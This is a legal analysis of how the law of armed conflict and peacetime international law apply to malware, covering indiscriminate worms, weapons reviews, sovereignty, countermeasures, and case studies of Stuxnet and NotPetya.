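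A worm's spread to civilian computers breaks this rule only if it causes harm there that is serious enough to count as collateral damage. Schmitt and the other experts considered the uncontrolled spread of harmless or merely annoying effects irrelevant. Their example was malware like Stuxnet that reaches many civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment.

Boothby puts more emphasis than the Tallinn experts on the danger of worms. He lists worms and viruses that spread their effects uncontrollably as possible examples of indiscriminate weapons. He also includes malware that reaches only the intended computer but by its nature harms civilians who depend on that computer, including people the attacker may not know about. His test is whether the weapon reasonably limits its damaging effect to the target. He and the Tallinn experts differ mostly in emphasis, because he also excludes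 temporary inconvenience from damage.

Lawyers can usually separate a conventional weapon's design from the way soldiers use it. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd. But the design of a worm that runs on its own largely determines its use, because its author decides in advance what it will look for and where it can spread.

### Scenario 10, one fact at a time

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, which Mačák wrote, State A builds a worm for use in war. The worm spreads through any network it can reach, including civilian ones. On each computer it looks for a particular programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. Several states use this controller for the automated maintenance of military equipment.

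If the worm does not find the controller, it tries to spread further and then shuts itself down on that computer. If it finds the controller, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines damage the equipment they are supposed to service. In tests, it also slowed each infected computer significantly for a short time.

The worm is a weapon because it can destroy equipment. Mačák concludes that it can be aimed because it searches for a military system. State A cannot fully control its spread, but a brief slowdown is only an inconvenience. The worm is therefore not indiscriminate by nature.

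Suppose infected civilian computers instead stop working for two days and then recover without help. Israel would still see no damage, and France probably would not either, because nobody has to repair anything. Costa Rica would count the temporary failure as damage. If State A took that view, it would have to consider the worm unlawful, because the harm would spread uncontrollably through civilian networks.

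If the computers do not recover until their owners reinstall the operating system, whether the worm is lawful would depend on which country's lawyers reviewed it. France would count this as damage too, and Israel would still not count it. The Tallinn experts who accepted some loss of function as damage were divided over this case.

Suppose instead that the worm targets the same military equipment and spreads in the same way, but burns out a component in every civilian computer it enters. This is physical damage on any of these views. State A cannot release the worm without spreading this damage, so the worm is now clearly unlawful.

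State A might be able to correct this version by making the worm copy itself only within a fixed list of enemy military networks. If that limit worked in tests, State A could contain the damage, and the worm would no longer be indiscriminate by nature.

A kill switch, which stops the worm from spreading further, may help less because it cannot repair components that have already burned out and may not work on copies that cannot receive the command. It would be more useful for the original worm if that worm began to spread or behave in a way State A had not expected. Mačák treats an effective kill switch as evidence that a worm is lawful, and the ICRC recommended in 2021 that armies build kill switches into their malware.

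Changing the target can also change the answer. In the version that only slows civilian computers, the worm would damage buses as well as tanks if civilian bus depots used the same controller. Mačák's checklist includes how likely the worm is to find the controller outside the military. If the controller is common there and the worm cannot tell military machinery from civilian, State A cannot aim it properly. If State A removed the check for the controller altogether and the worm damaged any machinery it found, it would plainly be indiscriminate.

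The original facts contain a similar problem that Mačák does not discuss. Because several states use the controller, the worm might damage a neutral country's military equipment, which is not a lawful target in State A's war. State A should therefore make the worm check for something specific to the enemy as well as for the controller.

### Unlawful use of a lawful weapon

A particular use of malware may still be unlawful even if the malware itself complies with Rule 105. Rule 111 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that are not directed at a specific military objective. For example, a state would break this rule by releasing a harmful worm without trying to find out whether the enemy's forces used the targeted system.

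*Scenario 22* in CCDCOE's toolkit describes an army that puts malware into the enemy's air defence missiles. Some missiles explode on their launchpads, which is a lawful way to destroy a military target. Others fly off course and hit cities. The toolkit classifies the operation that sent them off course as indiscriminate because the army could have foreseen that missiles without working controls would strike civilians.

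Under Rule 113, on proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Indirect harm counts if it is foreseeable. If the worm in Scenario 10 slowed an office computer, it might only annoy a worker, but if it slowed a computer in an intensive care unit, it could kill a patient. If State A knows that the worm is likely to reach hospitals, it has to weigh those expected deaths against the military advantage.

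Commanders also have to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm. For malware, this requires good intelligence about what is connected to the target and who relies on it.

The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem" to help attackers identify some protected systems. It would mark medical units' computers, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. A worm could be built to look for the mark and leave those computers alone. The CCDCOE tested the technology in a 2025 exercise, but states have not yet decided how to adopt it in law. Liivoja cautions in a Lieber Institute essay that the emblem would not cover all health data, because the law gives special protection only to certain medical staff and units.

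#### The Viasat attack

In February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, malware called AcidRain erased modems on the Viasat satellite network. More than 20 governments attributed the attack to Russia. Ukraine's armed forces used some of the modems for command and control, so Russia had a military reason to disable them. But the attack also affected tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines.

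Zavorotko considers this a clear violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The extent of the civilian disruption supports her view, especially if Russia could have erased only the Ukrainian military's modems. Her conclusion assumes that erasing a modem is an attack. Under the strictest view, an attack requires physical damage, while most of the Tallinn experts would ask whether the owners had to replace any parts.

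Ukrainian officials said the operation had no tactical impact because their forces had backup communications. This does not prove that the operation was disproportionate, because proportionality depends on how the civilian harm compares with the advantage the attacker expected beforehand. Russia may have expected to cut off Ukrainian commanders at the start of the invasion, which would have been a considerable advantage.

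### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do so when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. A state therefore has to start reviewing malware in peacetime, while its programmers can still change the design.

The duties of states outside the treaty are less clear. Costa Rica considers the duty customary law, which would bind all states. The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions' obligation to ensure respect for the law. According to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland share this view.

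The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Article 36 is customary law. They agreed in Rule 110 that every state must make sure its cyber weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. Most thought a state outside the treaty could do this without a formal review, by taking advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command.

They also disagreed about whether states must formally review methods of warfare. If malware is only a method, as Biller and Schmitt argue, a state outside the treaty could more easily claim that it owes no formal review. Parties to the treaty could not make that argument, because Article 36 expressly includes methods.

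The United States reviews the legality of new weapons although it has not joined the treaty. In 2012 the State Department's legal adviser described at least two stages of review. Lawyers first decide whether a new weapon is unlawful in itself, and later examine each operation that uses it. *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, quotes an earlier Pentagon report, which accepted that the law of war applies in cyberspace but said that some unique aspects of cyberspace might need clarification. According to the manual, a review of a weapon with cyber capabilities would probably assess whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate.

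#### What reviewers examine

Reviewers first look for a specific ban on the weapon. They find none for malware, so they turn to the general rules and ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature or would cause unnecessary suffering. The second question rarely matters for code, but the Tallinn experts imagined an attacker who takes over an enemy soldier's pacemaker. Stopping the heart to kill him could be lawful, but repeatedly stopping and restarting it before he dies would not be.

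Reviewers may also need to consider the environment, because Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. States party to the protocol must check the weapon against all the international law that binds them, not just the law of armed conflict.

They assess the malware's normal or expected use and do not have to predict every possible misuse. For State A's worm, they would want to know how it recognises the controller, how it spreads, what it does to other computers and whether the kill switch works. Laboratory tests can answer some of these questions, but they are less useful for predicting how far the worm will travel, because that depends on networks State A may know little about.

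Some cyber capabilities do not need a review because, as Canada points out, they are neither weapons nor means or methods of warfare. Costa Rica wants states to review ransomware and other malware that they design or expect to use in armed conflict. Under the narrow view of damage, a program that only encrypts files might not qualify as a weapon, although it could still be a method of warfare.

#### When the code changes

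An army may use the same type of missile for decades after its lawyers approve it. Malware changes much more often, because enemies fix the flaws it exploits and each target has different systems. CCDCOE notes that many cyber tools can be used only once or need significant changes for each use.

Article 36 applies to new weapons but does not define how much a program must change to count as new. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, identifies this as one of the main unresolved questions. Reviewers could sensibly ask whether the change might affect any of their conclusions. If State A's programmers only rename files to avoid antivirus software, the worm will still look for the same controller and do the same harm. If they change how it recognises the controller, the lawyers should review again whether it can be aimed.

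A new exploit can matter just as much, even if the payload stays the same. If the original worm spread only on USB sticks, a new version that spreads over the internet might reach far more civilian computers, including types State A never tested it on. A slowdown that was harmless on an office PC could be dangerous on hospital equipment.

Germany has observed that developing cyber tools often coincides with planning a specific operation. The weapons review and the precautions before an attack remain separate duties, but lawyers may examine much of the same evidence for both. Boothby similarly argues that when an army builds a weapon for a known target, reviewers assessing unnecessary suffering should consider the circumstances of that operation.

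The toolkit suggests placing a legal adviser close enough to the operators to give timely advice on changes. This is practical if a person makes each change and can wait for an answer. It would work less well for software that changes its own behaviour after release, because the adviser would have to approve the changes in advance.

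## Peacetime rules between states

Most state cyber operations, such as copying a rival's files or shutting down a ministry's website, take place outside armed conflict, so the rules on attacks in war do not apply. The UN Charter and customary international law still limit what one state may do to another.

A state breaks these rules only if an operation is legally its own and breaches a duty it owes to another state. Schmitt (2020) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that whatever an army or intelligence agency does counts as the state's own act. A private hacker's acts also count if the hacker follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. A criminal gang working for itself breaks national law but not these rules.

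The table lists breaches from most to least grave, with the rule numbers from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Some of the examples come from a 2026 position paper by the Government of Slovenia and from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025).

| Breach | Rule | Malware that would meet the test | Malware that would not |
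|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | 71 | Disables air traffic control and makes an airliner crash | Wrecks one pump at an unstaffed waterworks |
| Use of force | 68, 69 | Destroys the generators of a power station | Takes a ministry's website offline for an afternoon |
| Prohibited intervention | 66 | Changes the vote count in an election | Posts false stories about a candidate from hijacked accounts |
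| Violation of sovereignty | 4 | Ruins a foreign company's hard drives | Tries to enter a foreign network but fails |
| Failure to stop harm from one's own territory | 6, 7 | Takes orers from a local server that the government knows about and could shut down | Passes through the country's networks without the government's knowledge |

### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. Most states keep this distinction, so malware can violate Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to use force in return. The United States does not make this distinction, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO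 allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary of a 2026 CCDCOE paper.

Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. A lawyer would compare malware that destroys a power station's turbines with a bomb that does the same. Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, is the usual test case.

The comparison is harder when nothing breaks. The Tallinn experts listed eight factors that they expected states to consider:

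- severity, meaning how much harm the operation does, how widely and for how long;
- immediacy, or how soon the harm appears;
- directness, or how closely the harm follows from the operation;
- invasiveness, or how far the operation penetrates a protected system;
- measurability, or how easily the victim can identify and count the harm;
- military character, or how closely the operation is connected with armed forces;
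- state involvement;
- presumptive legality, or whether the law generally permits acts of that kind, as it does propaganda and economic pressure.

Severity is the most important factor, and injury or physical damage that is more than trivial is enough on its own. The experts offered the list to predict how states would judge an operation, not as a legal test.

Malware that erased a country's bank records would do severe, fast and easily measured harm without causing physical damage. Slovenia accepts that an operation with no physical effects may sometimes be a use of force, and it treats deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure as a valuable indicator of one. New Zealand includes significant damage to the functioning of the state among the effects that can make an operation a use of force. The African Union's common position, in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*,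 focuses on physical damage, injury and death, but it also mentions permanently disabling infrastructure.

States have not agreed on a more exact threshold. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) record in *International law* that Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland wanted specific wording in a UN working group's final report in July 2025. Israel and Russia resisted because views still differed.

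### Prohibited intervention

An operation that falls well short of force can still be an unlawful intervention. Under the ICJ's 1986 judgment, the operation must be coercive and must concern a matter that international law leaves each state free to decide, such as its elections, taxes or foreign policy.

In 2019, the Dutch government defined coercion as compelling a state to do, or not do, something against its will. Schmitt reads this strictly, requiring that the victim have no reasonable choice left. False stories about a candidate may be harmful, but voters can still decide for themselves. They lose that ability if malware changes the vote count.

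The African Union sets a lower threshold for coercion. It defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, even if some choice remains, and considers failed attempts unlawful too. New Zealand also goes further than Schmitt on disinformation, saying that a long, coordinated campaign might break the rule against intervention if it significantly undermined a country's public health efforts during a pandemic.

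Whether a cyber operation counts as intervention can depend on its purpose, even when the code is identical. Schmitt imagines a state that secretly uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is not intervention if the state only wants the money, but it is if the state wants to force the country to send its goods through the attacker's logistics network, because that coerces the country over its trade policy.

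### Whether an intrusion violates sovereignty

Many intrusions coerce nobody. Whether they break any rule between states depends on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and government.

According to Schmitt and the other Tallinn experts, a state can violate another's sovereignty in two ways. The first is to cause harmful effects on the other's territory, whether the computers there belong to the government or a company. A 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers, and the company had to replace hard drives. That damage would violate sovereignty if a state was behind the operation. The second way, which requires no damage, is to interfere with a function that belongs only to governments, such as collecting taxes, or to carry out such a function on foreign territory.

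Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. In his 2018 speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Attorney General Jeremy Wright accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but said he could not derive from it a specific ban on cyber activity beyond prohibited intervention. The UK government repeated this position in 2021, arguing that any such ban must be clearly established in customary law or a treaty, and restated it in 2022. On this view, a foreign agency could ruin a British company's hard drives without breaching international law, as long as it did not coerce the government or use force.

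France took almost the opposite position in 2019. It holds that a state breaches French sovereignty through any cyberattack on French systems or any effect it produces on French territory by digital means. The Netherlands also accepted that year that sovereignty is a binding rule, but described the threshold for a breach in less detail.

In January 2024, the African Union, which has 55 members, took the position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another country is unlawful. It rejected a minimum threshold of harm, arguing that one would favour the most powerful states because they have the best technical capabilities. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) welcomes this position because it covers spies who copy data from a foreign server without causing damage. The Tallinn experts, by contrast, thought peacetime cyber espionage was not unlawful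 in itself, though the method used could be.

More recent statements fall between the positions of Britain and the African Union. In June 2025 New Zealand confirmed that sovereignty is a rule, but said that only significant harmful effects breach it. Slovenia includes even a temporary loss of function in its threshold, but refers to an "intention to cause such harm". The table applies these positions to an operation that is neither force nor intervention and does not affect government functions.

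| Position | A program copies files and leaves | A worm disables computers for a day | A worm ruins hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| New Zealand | No breach | Depends on how significant the effects are | Breach if the harm is significant |
| Slovenia | Probably no breach | Breach, if intended | Breach, if intended |
| France | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
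| African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Britain is losing its argument that sovereignty is not a rule. ComplexDiscovery reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members have a national position or share the EU's, and that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule. The United States has given Britain some support. Schmitt thinks the view that the rule exists is more defensible, based on treaties, state practice and court decisions.

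The threshold is still disputed. Schmitt suggests that other states may avoid a test as broad as France's because it could bar their own operations. The African Union's test has the same problem, since many governments spy on foreign networks and few would want to call all of that spying illegal. But the African Union's concern about powerful states is reasonable, because a government that cannot hack others gains little from a rule that tolerates minor intrusions.

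The choice of threshold affects police work as well as spying. Japan's new law lets officers disable attackers' servers abroad. The African Union would regard that as unlawful enforcement on foreign territory even if it did no harm. New Zealand would allow necessary defensive measures with "minimally destructive effects". When the FBI removed the PlugX malware, it avoided the question by sending the deletion command only to computers in the United States.

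### Harm from a state's own territory

A government may also be responsible for malware that it did not write or release. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence". The *Tallinn Manual* applies it only to operations with serious adverse consequences.

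If a wiper attacking hospitals abroad receives its commands from a server in a local data centre, and the foreign government sends proof, the host government has to take reasonable steps to stop the attack. Slovenia adds that a state unable to stop the activity should do its utmost to reduce the harm and warn the target. The African Union takes account of a state's money and technical skill, so a poor country does not breach its duty merely by acting more slowly than a rich one could have.

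States differ over how much the host government must know before the duty applies. Slovenia and the African Union include cases in which it should have known. New Zealand would require actual knowledge, and says states do not have to monitor every network because that would be impractical and could threaten privacy. It is also not convinced that the duty binds states in cyberspace. Britain and the United States say it is not yet binding, but most NATO allies disagree.

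The UN's voluntary norms of responsible behaviour include a similar expectation. Government experts drew up 11 norms in 2015, and all UN members later reaffirmed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. Another norm, which ICT4Peace (2026) counts among the key constraints, tells states not to target critical civilian infrastructure. The norms are not law because negotiators presented them as shared expectations and discussed binding law separately. This also let states that wanted a new treaty, including Russia, China and Iran, reach agreement with a large group that considered existing law sufficient. A state that ignores a norm owes no reparation unless it also breaks a binding rule. The talks have since moved to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism. At its first substantive session in July 2026, the EU again argued that existing law was fit for purpose, according to EEAS's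 *EU Statement* (2026).

### What a victim state may do

A victim state can always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cutting the other state off from servers on the victim's territory. It does not have to show that the other state broke the law.

Countermeasures are responses that would normally be unlawful. For example, if State A's intelligence service erases the computers of State B's tax authority, State B might disable some of State A's government servers until the operation stops.

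State B can take countermeasures only if State A has already breached international law. In most states' view, interfering with tax collection is a breach because it violates sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, so in its view State B would have to show prohibited intervention or a use of force. Denying the rule therefore also gives victims fewer opportunities to respond.

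State B must then attribute the breach to State A. Evidence that the malware resembles State A's earlier tools helps, but it does not prove who gave the order. Slovenia distinguishes this technical finding from the legal one, and both from the political decision to name the culprit. New Zealand says a state must be sufficiently confident in its attribution but has no general duty to publish the evidence. If State B blames the wrong country, most of the Tallinn experts would hold State B responsible for the mistake. Some would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake.

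A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must not amount to force. State B could, for example, disable comparable government systems but not a whole country's banking network. It does not have to target the computers that State A used or respond by cyber means. It could instead suspend a duty under a trade treaty. The aim must be to make State A stop or repair the damage, not to punish it, and the effects should be reversible as far as possible.

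Before taking countermeasures, State B should normally call on State A to stop, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard statement of these rules, lets a state skip that notice when it urgently needs countermeasures to preserve its rights. France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a duty to give notice when a warning would let the other side prepare. Britain objects that notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. These exceptions are sensible, but a government could use them to avoid giving notice in almost any cyber case.

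In limited circumstances, New Zealand would let a victim state ask other states to join in countermeasures. The African Union has reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful in cyberspace.

When the attacker is unknown, State B may be able to rely on necessity. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, such as the electricity supply, and no other way to protect it. State B may then act against a server in a country that did nothing wrong, provided it does not seriously harm that country's essential interests. State B cannot rely on necessity if it helped create the danger.

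A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Slovenia would consider a series of smaller operations together when deciding whether an armed attack has occurred. New Zealand accepts self-defence against an imminent attack, which the African Union considers controversial. The African Union would also require the attack to be attributable to a state.

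### Software that spreads or acts by itself

None of these rules depends on whether a program copies itself or chooses its next step. Schmitt concludes that a violation of sovereignty depends on the nature of the effects, and that autonomy makes no legal difference. But both abilities can change the facts to which a lawyer applies the rules.

A worm can affect more countries than its author intended. In one of Schmitt's examples, State A responds to State B's breach of international law with a lawful countermeasure, but the program it uses also permanently disables computers in State C. State B's breach does not excuse the harm to State C, which did nothing wrong.

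Whether a state is responsible for effects it did not foresee depends on the rule. A state cannot commit a prohibited intervention by accident, because coercion requires intent, although New Zealand would sometimes infer that intent from the effects. Schmitt argues that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent, so a state that sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network violates the other state's sovereignty if the program unexpectedly damages that network. Slovenia's reference to intention suggests that intent is required. Schmitt's approach is fairer to the victim, which would otherwise have no claim to reparation, and it gives states a reason to test software whose behaviour they cannot easily predict.

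Control matters most for countermeasures. A worm that copies itself freely is hard to keep inside the responsible state's networks and hard to reverse. If the software also replies automatically, it would have to judge who was responsible for the attack and whether its reply was proportionate before a person could check. A wrong judgement could escalate the conflict, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*.

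Suppose a government agency releases Mender, the worm that repairs routers, to protect homes in its own country. Copies spread to a neighbouring state, and some old routers there stop working. The agency has not coerced the neighbour, and disabling a few routers is not a use of force. The African Union would find a violation of sovereignty as soon as Mender entered the first foreign router, while Britain would find none. New Zealand would consider how much harm Mender did, what it was for and which devices it affected. Slovenia might excuse the agency because it meant to repair the routers. The neighbour would have the same complaint if the agency had used the version of Mender that works out its own repairs.

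## Stuxnet and NotPetya under the same tests

Stuxnet and NotPetya were worms that spread around the world. Stuxnet damaged machinery at one Iranian plant and left other infected systems working. NotPetya ruined data wherever it ran, including at Ukrainian banks and a Danish shipping company. No international court has ruled on either worm, so legal assessments come from scholars, expert manuals and a few public statements by governments.

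### What Stuxnet did

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Small industrial computers control how fast the centrifuges spin. Stuxnet changed the instructions on these computers so that the centrifuges ran at the wrong speeds, and it hid the changes from the plant's operators. The centrifuges broke down "without any notice or apparent reason" (Singer, 2015, *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons*).

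Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government had admitted a role by March 2013, according to Lennard's 2013 article *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers*.

The best-known estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, based this on the number that Iran took out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. Some of those may have failed for other reasons. Lennard gives an estimate that the attacks set back Iran's nuclear programme by three years, which is harder to check because nobody knows how fast the programme would otherwise have moved.

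Symantec found that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was in development by November 2005 and in circulation two years later. It attacked the plant's valves instead of the centrifuges' speed. It spread less aggressively than later versions, travelling only in the project files that engineers use to program the controllers.

The attackers first used an agent to carry Stuxnet into Natanz on a USB stick, according to *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021). They later infected five outside contractors who worked there, and the worm also reached the contractors' other customers.

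Symantec began monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's command servers in July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The real total was probably higher, because the count left out computers that could not reach the servers, and Iran seems to have blocked connections to them in August.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010.

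The authors built in limits on how far the worm spread, where it did damage and how long it lasted:

- It copied itself across local networks and on removable drives, but not freely over the internet. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.
- It released its payload only if it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to devices that set motor speeds within a certain range. Natanz was known to run its centrifuges in that range.
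- The oldest version stopped spreading after 4 July 2009, and later versions had an end date of 24 June 2012.

The limit on Stuxnet's payload worked. Kaminska and colleagues note that the oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage. They also quote Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, who said the worm felt as if it had been "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers".

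### What NotPetya did

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, Russian military intelligence, the GRU, released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. The attackers had taken control of the program's update server. M.E.Doc was one of only two such programs approved for companies that worked with the Ukrainian government, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023), so it gave the attackers access to much of the economy.

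Once inside a network, NotPetya moved to other computers automatically and encrypted a part of the disk that a computer needs to start. It displayed a ransom demand, but no working key existed, so paying could not recover the data. The attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July. In *NotPetya (2017)*, Minárik concludes that the ransom was probably a cover and that the main aim was to cause economic loss in Ukraine.

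NotPetya disrupted Ukrainian banks, power companies, airports and metro services. The radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. According to Minárik, 80 percent of the affected systems were in Ukraine.

Most of the other victims were multinational companies whose Ukrainian offices shared an internal network with the rest of the business. A company that did not use M.E.Doc could also be infected through a private connection to the network of one that did. Victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, the food producer Mondelez and FedEx's delivery subsidiary TNT Express. A port in Mumbai stopped work. NotPetya even reached Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer.

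| Victim | Reported loss | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All victims | More than $10 billion | White House estimate |
| Merck | Up to $670 million | Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp |
| Maersk | $200 million to $300 million | The company's statement to investors |
| FedEx | About $300 million in one quarter | The company's financial results |

Maersk also reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. The companies' loss figures are hard to compare because each company decided what to count. Together the three companies account for about an eighth of the White House total, so most of that total depends on estimates of losses elsewhere.

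Better maintenance would have prevented some of the damage. Microsoft had patched a flaw that NotPetya used to spread more than three months before the attack. But the worm could also spread to updated computers by another method, so one unpatched machine could expose an otherwise well-maintained network.

### Seven questions about each worm

The legal answers in this table assume that a state was responsible for each worm.

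| Question | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic or autonomous? | Automatic | Automatic |
| Aimed? | Yes, at a particular set of machinery | At Ukraine generally, but not at any military target |
| Limited in effect? | Damage limited; spread only partly | No effective limit |
| Use of force? | Yes, according to all the Tallinn experts | Probably not |
| Armed attack? | Disputed | Probably not |
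| Breach of sovereignty? | Yes, unless sovereignty is not a separate rule | Yes in Ukraine, on most views; less certain elsewhere |
| Lawful in armed conflict? | The worm probably; its use would depend on the plant's military role | No, if it counts as an attack |

#### Design

Both worms followed fixed rules, so neither was autonomous. Stuxnet's checks were elaborate, but its developers had written every condition in advance, and it could not generate a new way to damage a plant that did not meet those conditions. NotPetya scanned for other vulnerable computers and repeated the same steps on each.

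Stuxnet was targeted because it checked for the machinery it was built to damage. NotPetya had no similar check, and the attackers released it through a program that any organisation paying tax in Ukraine might use, including foreign firms.

*Limiting Viral Spread*, by Kaminska and colleagues, reports that the malicious M.E.Doc update let the NotPetya attackers collect the unique number that Ukraine assigns to each organisation. The paper takes this as evidence that the attackers expected to reach many organisations and wanted to know which ones. The data collection also suggests that they could have withheld the destructive code from at least some civilian victims.

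The same difference explains their results under the limited-effects test. Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran but damaged only the intended plant. NotPetya damaged each computer it infected, so the harm grew as it spread.

#### Force and armed attack

In the 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, Schmitt and the other experts called Stuxnet, which physically damaged the centrifuges, a clear use of force. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that they had agreed unanimously.

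A use of force is lawful if the UN Security Council authorises it or the state using it is defending itself. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran over its enrichment programme but had not authorised force. The Tallinn experts left open the possibility of anticipatory self-defence, which means acting before an expected attack. That would be hard to argue here, because Iran was enriching uranium but had no nuclear weapon.

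The experts could not agree whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack, though some thought the damage to the centrifuges was serious enough. All the experts accepted that destroying property could meet the test, but they considered the law unclear about how much destruction it required. Natanz's great national importance supports calling the operation an armed attack, but no deaths were reported and Iran could replace the machines.

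The United States holds that any illegal use of force can be an armed attack, a view under which Stuxnet would probably qualify. This position is awkward for the US government because it is widely suspected of helping to build Stuxnet.

If Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran would have had the right to respond with force, but only if force was still necessary. Symantec thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm. Iran would therefore have needed evidence that more attacks were coming and evidence of who was responsible.

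NotPetya cost far more money than Stuxnet but is harder to call a use of force. Two weeks after the attack, Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, concluded that it was not serious enough on its own to be one, according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*. Kaminska and colleagues agree, because the worm caused no physical injury and its significant damage was limited to money and data.

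The opposite view is also defensible. The Tallinn experts accepted that some states might treat an operation that cripples an economy as force, even if nothing breaks. NotPetya disrupted banks, transport and power companies at the same time, so Ukraine could also have argued plausibly that it met New Zealand's test of significant damage to the functioning of the state. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that academics had discussed the possibility but that governments had not invoked it in their responses.

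If NotPetya was probably not a use of force, it was probably not an armed attack either. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case about a power grid, treats the absence of destructive effects as a strong reason not to find an armed attack. Some Tallinn experts, considering an operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange, would look at the extent of the harm instead of its type. They might have reached a different answer on NotPetya.

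Russia could not rely much on the argument that it never meant to hit Maersk or Merck. Most of the Tallinn experts thought an operation could be an armed attack regardless of intent, even against a third country that suffered only side effects. Denmark and the United States would still have had difficulty calling NotPetya an armed attack, because of the kind of harm they suffered.

#### Sovereignty

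Stuxnet broke equipment on Iranian territory, and according to NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, severely destructive operations clearly violate sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, but this position would not have helped the attackers, because a use of force is also unlawful under the British view unless an exception applies.

Sovereignty matters more for NotPetya, because the argument that the attack was a use of force is weak. In 2017 a legal researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre said the attack "could count as a violation of sovereignty", according to Kyiv Post. That was a cautious view, since France and the African Union would find a breach wherever the worm disabled a computer. New Zealand would probably find one in Ukraine, where the harm was plainly significant.

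The legal position is less certain for countries NotPetya reached by accident. Slovenia's view might excuse unintended effects in Denmark or India, but under Schmitt's approach those countries could complain too. Anyone who released the worm through software used by multinational companies should have expected it to cross borders.

In February 2018, Britain said NotPetya showed Russia's continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. That statement was in some tension with the legal position its attorney general set out in a speech three months later.

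#### The law of war

The law of war, which governs how each side may fight, covers Stuxnet only if there was an armed conflict. Iran was not openly at war with the United States or Israel in 2009 and 2010, and the Tallinn experts were divided over whether the damage at Natanz was enough to start an armed conflict. Lennard treated the answer as following from whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, but that question concerns the right of self-defence.

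If an army used the same worm during a war, the worm itself would probably be lawful, because it damages only the equipment it was built to target. The army would still have to show that the plant was a military objective, meaning that it contributed effectively to the enemy's military action and that damaging it offered a definite military advantage. A plant making material for the enemy's nuclear weapons could meet that test, but an attack on a plant making only fuel for civilian power stations would be much harder to justify.

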